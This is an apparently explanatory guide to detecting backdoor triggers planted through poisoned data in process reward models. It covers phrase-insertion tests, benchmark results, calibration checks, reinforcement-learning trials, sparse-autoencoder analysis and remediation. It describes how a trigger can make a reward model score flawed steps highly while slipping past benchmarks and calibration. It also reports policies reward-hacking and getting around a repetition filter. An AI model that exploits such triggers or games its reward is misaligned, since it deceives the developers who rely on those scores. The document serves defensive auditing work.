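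A language model can audit far more steps than a person can. *GREAT* (2025), which studies backdoors in preference data, tests this by giving GPT-5.2 a mixture of 450 clean and 50 poisoned examples, at first with only general knowledge of what backdoors look like. A real dataset would be harder to audit because poisoned examples would be much rarer. If a model flagged 90% of poisoned examples and 5% of clean ones, about two-thirds of its flags would be correct in that mixture. Among 800,000 labels with 800 poisoned ones, it would flag 720 poisoned labels and about 40,000 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

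Someone who downloads a finished PRM usually has no labels to recheck and has to start with the next test.

### Insert candidate phrases into wrong steps

To measure a trigger's effect directly, the auditor collects steps that people have marked as wrong, for example from ProcessBench, and scores each one with and without a candidate phrase, keeping the rest of the solution the same. Adding a few irrelevant words doesn't correct an error, so a PRM that detects errors should still give the step a low score. The auditor also records the scores of the next few steps to see whether the effect carries over.

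Suppose the auditor tests a phrase on 200 wrong steps, each from a different problem, and the 200 changes in score have a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error of the average change is

0.3/√200 ≈ 0.021

An average rise of 0.10 would then have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.06 to 0.14. A trigger that raised every score from 0.2 to 0.99 would produce an average rise of 0.79, or 37 standard errors. The assumed standard deviation is cautious for a harmless phrase. Tiwari and colleagues measured standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.08 for edits that kept a solution's meaning and 0.15 to 0.35 for edits that changed it. A phrase that fools the PRM on some steps but not others would have a standard deviation closer to the second range.

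Testing many phrases requires a stricter threshold. A harmless phrase has a 5% chance of producing an average rise above 0.035 (1.64 standard errors), so testing 1,000 harmless phrases would give about 50 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less by dividing the 5% by the number of phrases. For 1,000 phrases, each must reach a significance level of 0.005%, which means an average rise of at least 0.083. This higher threshold makes the test less sensitive. A trigger that worked on only one wrong step in ten would raise the average by 0.079, just below the threshold. With 400 pairs, the threshold would fall to 0.058 and the test would probably detect the trigger. Another option is to take the 20 phrases with the largest effects and retest them on 200 new steps, where the threshold is 0.06.

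A statistically significant rise in a PRM's scores isn't enough to identify a trigger, because ordinary phrases can also have small effects. The auditor will prefer to test low-scoring steps, since scores near 1 have little room to rise. But almost any edit tends to raise an unusually low score, so this choice can make an ordinary phrase's effect look larger. The auditor should therefore add harmless phrases of similar length to the same steps and look for a candidate trigger that raises scores far more than they do.

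Testing phrases the auditor already suspects takes little compute. With 1,000 phrases and 200 steps, the PRM has to score 200,000 edited solutions. If the PRM has 7 billion parameters and each solution is 500 tokens long, this takes about two hours on one GPU that performs 200 trillion operations per second. Searching without a list of suspected phrases is feasible only for very short triggers. Screening every token in a vocabulary of 150,000 on ten wrong steps each would take about 15 hours and could still detect an average score rise of 0.5 after correction. Screening every pair of tokens would take about 250 years.

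Smarter searches help only to a limited extent. In tests on backdoored language models, *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) ranked the true trigger first among 192 candidates on every suspect model, but a step-by-step search never found the trigger by itself. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), which trains poisoned language models to reconstruct their own triggers, tests each guess on a small batch of prompts because using all of them could take too much computation.

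The text that the PRM will score is a better source of candidate triggers. The auditor can have a policy write 100,000 solutions and look for phrases that are much more common in high-scoring wrong solutions than in other wrong solutions. This can find a trigger that the policy already writes fairly often, but it will miss one that the policy almost never writes. It will also miss a trigger that works only in certain subjects or at the start of a step, unless the auditor tests those subjects and positions separately.

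### Two published stress tests

Two benchmarks already measure how PRM scores respond to edited solutions. PRM-BiasBench, which Tiwari and colleagues first presented in 2025, applies eight kinds of edit to solutions from ProcessBench. GPT-4o made the edits and checked that each worked as intended, and people reviewed any pair of original and edited solutions whose scores differed by more than 0.5. The table gives the average change in a solution's score, with the standard deviation in brackets.

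| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| More words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Fewer words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Different question | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| False assumption in a step | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
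| Question removed | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

The first four edits keep the meaning and barely changed either PRM's scores. The other four should lower the score a lot, but often didn't. Adding a false assumption to a step lowered the Skywork model's score by only 0.15 on average. The results for mismatched questions are less clear. Tiwari and colleagues write that the Skywork model reliably penalises a solution to a different question and that the Qwen model largely fails to, but the averages in the table suggest the opposite.

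PRM-BiasBench mostly tests whether high scores fall when they should. The Qwen model's scores fell by 0.85 on average, so the unedited solutions must have averaged at least 0.85. A trigger raises scores that should stay low, so an auditor would have to add a ninth edit that inserts phrases into wrong steps.

EST-PRM comes closer to this. Shihab and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write five solutions to each of 1,000 problems, and corrupted half of them by adding an error near the middle. Filtering left 4,687 solutions. They then changed each solution in three ways that should not affect whether it is correct. They added steps that restate earlier work, reordered steps that don't depend on each other, or began every step with one of seven confident phrases, such as "Clearly," or "By definition,". The table shows how often the solution's score rose by more than a tenth of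 its original value.

| PRM | Extra steps | Reordered steps | Confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| RLHFlow | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Skywork | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |

RLHFlow's low figures are not a reason to prefer it, because its scores hardly tracked correctness to begin with, with a correlation of 0.10 compared with 0.38 to 0.43 for the other four. A relative threshold also treats scores unevenly. A rise from 0.020 to 0.023 counts as inflation, while a score above 0.91 can never rise enough to count.

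The confident phrases are the closest thing to a trigger test in either benchmark, and they lowered the correlation with correctness only slightly, by at most 0.02. For Math-Shepherd the drop was 0.011, about the same as the 0.012 from neutral filler text. Each step received one of the seven phrases at random, so the results don't show whether any single phrase had a stronger effect. Reporting results for each phrase separately would make this part of EST-PRM a small version of the insertion test.

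Shihab and colleagues also used Math-Shepherd to test three ways of detecting edited solutions. The best one combined the PRM with a language-model critic. It caught 19% of solutions with extra steps and 34% of reordered ones, with false alarms on 5 to 6% of ordinary solutions. A method that looked for unusual scores caught none, because the edited solutions' scores stayed within the normal range. A trigger would cause the same problem, because you can't tell from a score of 0.99 whether a step is flawed or sound.

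A poisoned PRM could pass both benchmarks because it behaves normally on text without its trigger. If the trigger phrase occurs in one step in a million and the 4,687 solutions in EST-PRM have ten steps each, there is less than a 5% chance that the phrase appears in the benchmark at all. Even if it did, one inflated score would barely change the averages. Failing the benchmarks doesn't indicate poisoning either, since PRMs with no known tampering do badly on parts of both.

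### Compare scores with fresh completions

Some phrases raise a PRM's score for a good reason. For example, "Wait, let me check that" after a wrong step may prompt the policy to find its mistake, so a PRM that estimates the chance of success should raise its score. To tell such a phrase from a trigger, the auditor can sample completions with and without the phrase and compare how often they reach the right answer. The invented figures below show three possible results.

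| Phrase | Change in PRM score | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless filler | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| A prompt to check the work | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Planted trigger | +0.79 | 0.00 |

Comparing scores with and without the phrase is essential because untampered PRMs already overestimate success. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with the results of fresh completions from six language models, grouping similar scores and measuring the average gap between predicted and actual success. On MATH-500, the gap was 0.10 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and 0.28 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, it reached 0.51 for a Qwen-based reasoning model.

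Park and colleagues say that the overestimation is worse for weak models and hard problems. Their figures support this for hard problems, but the pattern for weak models holds only on MATH-500. On AIME, the weakest model had the smallest gap and the two reasoning models had the largest. Some of the gap may come from the Qwen PRM's design, since it detects errors instead of estimating success.

An auditor can't detect a rare trigger from overall calibration figures. If one prefix in 1,000 contains the trigger phrase and its score is 0.79 too high, the average overestimate rises by less than 0.001. Park and colleagues and *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) both use the Positive Brier score, which averages the squared overestimates and ignores underestimates. This score has the same limitation unless the auditor computes it separately for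 prefixes with the phrase.

Recalibrating the PRM doesn't remove a trigger if the calibration data doesn't contain the trigger phrase. Park and colleagues reduced the calibration gap for the Qwen-based reasoning model on AIME from 0.51 to 0.07 by retraining the PRM's output layer. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) also improved the Qwen PRM's calibration in most of its tests. Either method could make average scores more accurate while a step with the trigger phrase still scored far too high.

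*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that the fraction of completions that succeed is only an estimate of the true probability. With eight completions and a true success rate of 30%, the standard error is 0.16, which is too large to judge a single prefix. Averaging over 200 prefixes reduces the standard error of the difference between the two versions to about 0.016, which is small enough. This takes 3,200 completions per phrase, so the auditor should save the test for the few phrases that stand out in the insertion test. The completions should come from a model that was not trained with the suspect PRM, because a model that was might reason differently when it sees the phrase.

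### Run a short trial of reinforcement learning

A training trial can find phrases that the auditor never thought to test. The auditor trains a small policy on the PRM's scores, samples its solutions throughout training, and counts how often each short phrase appears. A second run from the same starting model, rewarded only for correct answers, serves as a control. A phrase is suspicious if it spreads under the PRM but not in the control run, especially if the PRM's reward climbs while accuracy stays flat. If a phrase goes from 2 to 60 appearances in samples of 2,000 solutions, the auditor can run the insertion test on it.

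Tiwari and colleagues recommend this kind of stress test before deploying a PRM. Their runs on untampered PRMs show that flat accuracy can occur without a planted trigger, and their rephrasing test can't identify which words a PRM favours.

Accidental weaknesses in the PRM can also end the trial too early. If the policy starts repeating a stock sentence within 100 updates, it stops writing the varied text in which a trigger might appear. Adding a reward for correct answers should delay this, but accuracy may then rise while the trigger spreads, so the auditor should investigate any phrase that becomes more frequent unusually fast under the PRM.

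A short trial can also miss a rare phrase. If the policy initially writes a phrase in 1 of every 100,000 solutions, the phrase has a 40% chance of appearing at all in 100 updates of 512 solutions each. To improve the odds for suspected phrases, the auditor can first fine-tune the trial policy to write each of them occasionally, along with harmless phrases for comparison, and then check which phrases become more frequent during the trial.

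This test probably takes the most compute of the behavioural tests, since it requires two training runs and tens of thousands of new solutions. It makes most sense for a developer who already plans to train a model with the PRM and can run the trial at a small scale first. A team that only uses the PRM for search can instead look for phrases that recur in high-scoring wrong solutions.

### Examine internal features

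An auditor with access to the PRM's weights can also examine its internal states, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that describes each state as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a type of calculation or a particular phrase. A trigger might then appear as a feature that is active in flawed steps that the PRM scores highly.

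Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, tried something similar on two real PRMs, Math-Shepherd and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They trained an autoencoder for every layer, using 18,000 solutions with more than 190,000 steps. They then compared wrong steps that had high scores with all other steps, and kept the features whose average activity differed by more than four standard errors. (The "backdoor correction" in the paper's subtitle is a term from causal statistics and has nothing to do with planted triggers.)

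To correct a score, they set a selected feature to each of its usual values, rescored the step each time, and averaged the scores, weighting each by how common its value was. The corrected score does not depend on whether the feature was active in that step. For a rare trigger, nearly all of the average would come from values where the feature is inactive, so most of the trigger's inflation of the score should disappear. This would work only if the autoencoder had learned a separate feature for the trigger, which is unlikely if its training data never contained the phrase.

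The correction raised the accuracy of beam search from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on grade-school problems, averaged over three policies and both PRMs. However, it lowered the scores of overrated wrong steps by only about 0.04 on average, so it fixed only a small part of the problem. The search for features also needs a correction for multiple testing. The autoencoder has 32,768 features per layer for an internal state of 4,096 numbers, and about two of these features would pass the four-standard-error threshold by chance.

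A feature that responds to strange text is weak evidence of a planted trigger. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and found that 80% of the reasoning features they analysed responded to formatting, such as whitespace and punctuation, instead of mathematics. To test for a trigger, an auditor still has to insert the strange text into wrong steps and measure how the model's scores change.

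The best evidence on a real backdoor comes from *Preference Instability in Reward Models*. Rando and Tramèr had trained one of the paper's four reward models on data that was 10% poisoned, with "SUDO" in the prompt as the trigger. On a dataset about harmful requests, adding the trigger reversed 92.5% of the model's correct preferences. A classifier using sparse features distinguished pairs with the trigger from clean ones with 92.7% accuracy, compared with 54.3% for one using the raw internal state. Suppressing the 200 features that the trigger activated most restored the correct preference in 95.1% of cases and preserved 95.6% of preferences on clean pairs. Suppressing 200 random features restored the correct preference in only 14.1% of cases.

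These results depend on knowing the trigger, because the researchers used examples with and without "SUDO" to train the classifier and choose the features. They also tested new versions of two other kinds of edit on a different reward model, where detection accuracy fell from 93.9% to 83.1% for new stock phrases and from 94.6% to 72.5% for paraphrases by a different language model. They did not test a new backdoor trigger. The method is therefore better suited to confirming and suppressing a known trigger than to discovering one. It can also highlight the words that activate the suspicious features, which could help an auditor narrow a long suspect passage down to a phrase.

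*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) relies less on known examples. It trains one model to exploit a reward model and a second to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal state. Like the training trial, this method could find only triggers that the first model happens to write.

Another approach changes how the model turns its internal state into a score. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, edited eight reward models that score whole responses. In these models, the score is w · h, where h is the internal state and w is a fixed list of weights. Suppose an unwanted feature shifts h in a direction v of length 1. The edit replaces w with

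w − α(w · v)v

With α = 1, a shift along v no longer changes the score, and a larger α reverses the shift's original effect. Liu and colleagues estimated several such directions from pairs of good and deceptive responses in which the model had preferred the deceptive one. On the kinds of deception they targeted, the edited models preferred the good response 21.1 percentage points more often. They did not test the effect on a policy trained with the edited models.

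The edit could work on a PRM with a simple scoring layer if a known trigger shifts the model's internal state in roughly the same direction each time. The formula doesn't apply directly to the Qwen PRMs, because they compute the score with a small network instead of a single list of weights. The table shows how closely each study resembles a test on a poisoned PRM.

| Study | Tested PRMs | Tested a planted backdoor |
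|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Yes, two | No |
| Dontsov and colleagues | Yes, one | No |
| *Preference Instability in Reward Models* | No | Yes, with a known trigger in the prompt |
| Liu and colleagues | No | No |

### Respond to a positive finding

If a phrase raises the scores of wrong steps far more than similar phrases do, and fresh completions show no matching rise in success, the developer should stop using the PRM's scores, whether or not someone planted the weakness. A search can use majority voting or an outcome check instead. A training run should pause, because every further update may reinforce the phrase. The developer should also keep the weights, labels and logs, which may show where the problem came from and which other models it reached.

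The next step is to retrain the PRM on checked labels. The auditor rechecks the labels on every step that contains the phrase or a close variant, along with other labels from the same source. Training should start from a base model that the developer trusts, not from the suspect PRM, because further training on clean data may not fully remove the trigger, as Tong and colleagues found with a poisoned judge. The auditor must then repeat the insertion test on the new PRM with the original phrase, its variants and a fresh set of wrong steps. If the labels aren't available, the developer has to replace the PRM or do without one.

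Replacing a backdoored PRM doesn't fix policies already trained on it. The trigger phrase hid errors from the old PRM, so training did less to discourage them, and the policy may have learned flawed reasoning that persists. Subtracting a penalty whenever the policy writes the phrase would probably remove the phrase, but it wouldn't improve the reasoning, because the penalty is the same whether the step is sound or flawed.

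If the PRM still rewards similar phrases, the policy may also switch to a variant that the penalty doesn't cover, much as the policies in *Stop Summation* got around a repetition filter. The experiments by Liu and colleagues offer a loose parallel inside reward models, where the most visible feature of a problem may also be only a small part of it. Removing only a general style direction lowered the average preference for good responses by 0.8 points on the targeted kinds of deception, while removing the full directions raised it by 16.7 points.

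A penalty can also prevent later training from correcting some of the damage. Suppose the policy has learned to reason carelessly after writing the phrase. Once the penalty stops it from writing the phrase, later training has no examples of the careless reasoning to correct. The carelessness could then survive, as the backdoor in *Malice in Agentland* did, and return if the phrase later appeared in a user's prompt or a retrieved document.

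The developer therefore has to retest each affected policy in several ways, using a version saved before it trained on the poisoned PRM as the baseline:

- **Ordinary use.** Count how often each version writes the phrase and its variants.
- **Phrase blocked.** Prevent both versions from writing the phrase, and have people or an unrelated PRM check the reasoning as well as the answers.
- **Phrase supplied.** Put the phrase into the prompt or an early step, and check whether the later reasoning gets worse.

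Small losses take many samples to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 60% to 57%, the developer needs about 4,200 solutions from each version of the policy, ideally each to a different problem. If the affected policy does worse than the baseline on any of these tests, the safest course is to return to the saved version and repeat the training with a clean reward. Models trained on the policy's solutions and PRMs trained on the poisoned PRM's labels need the same tests.
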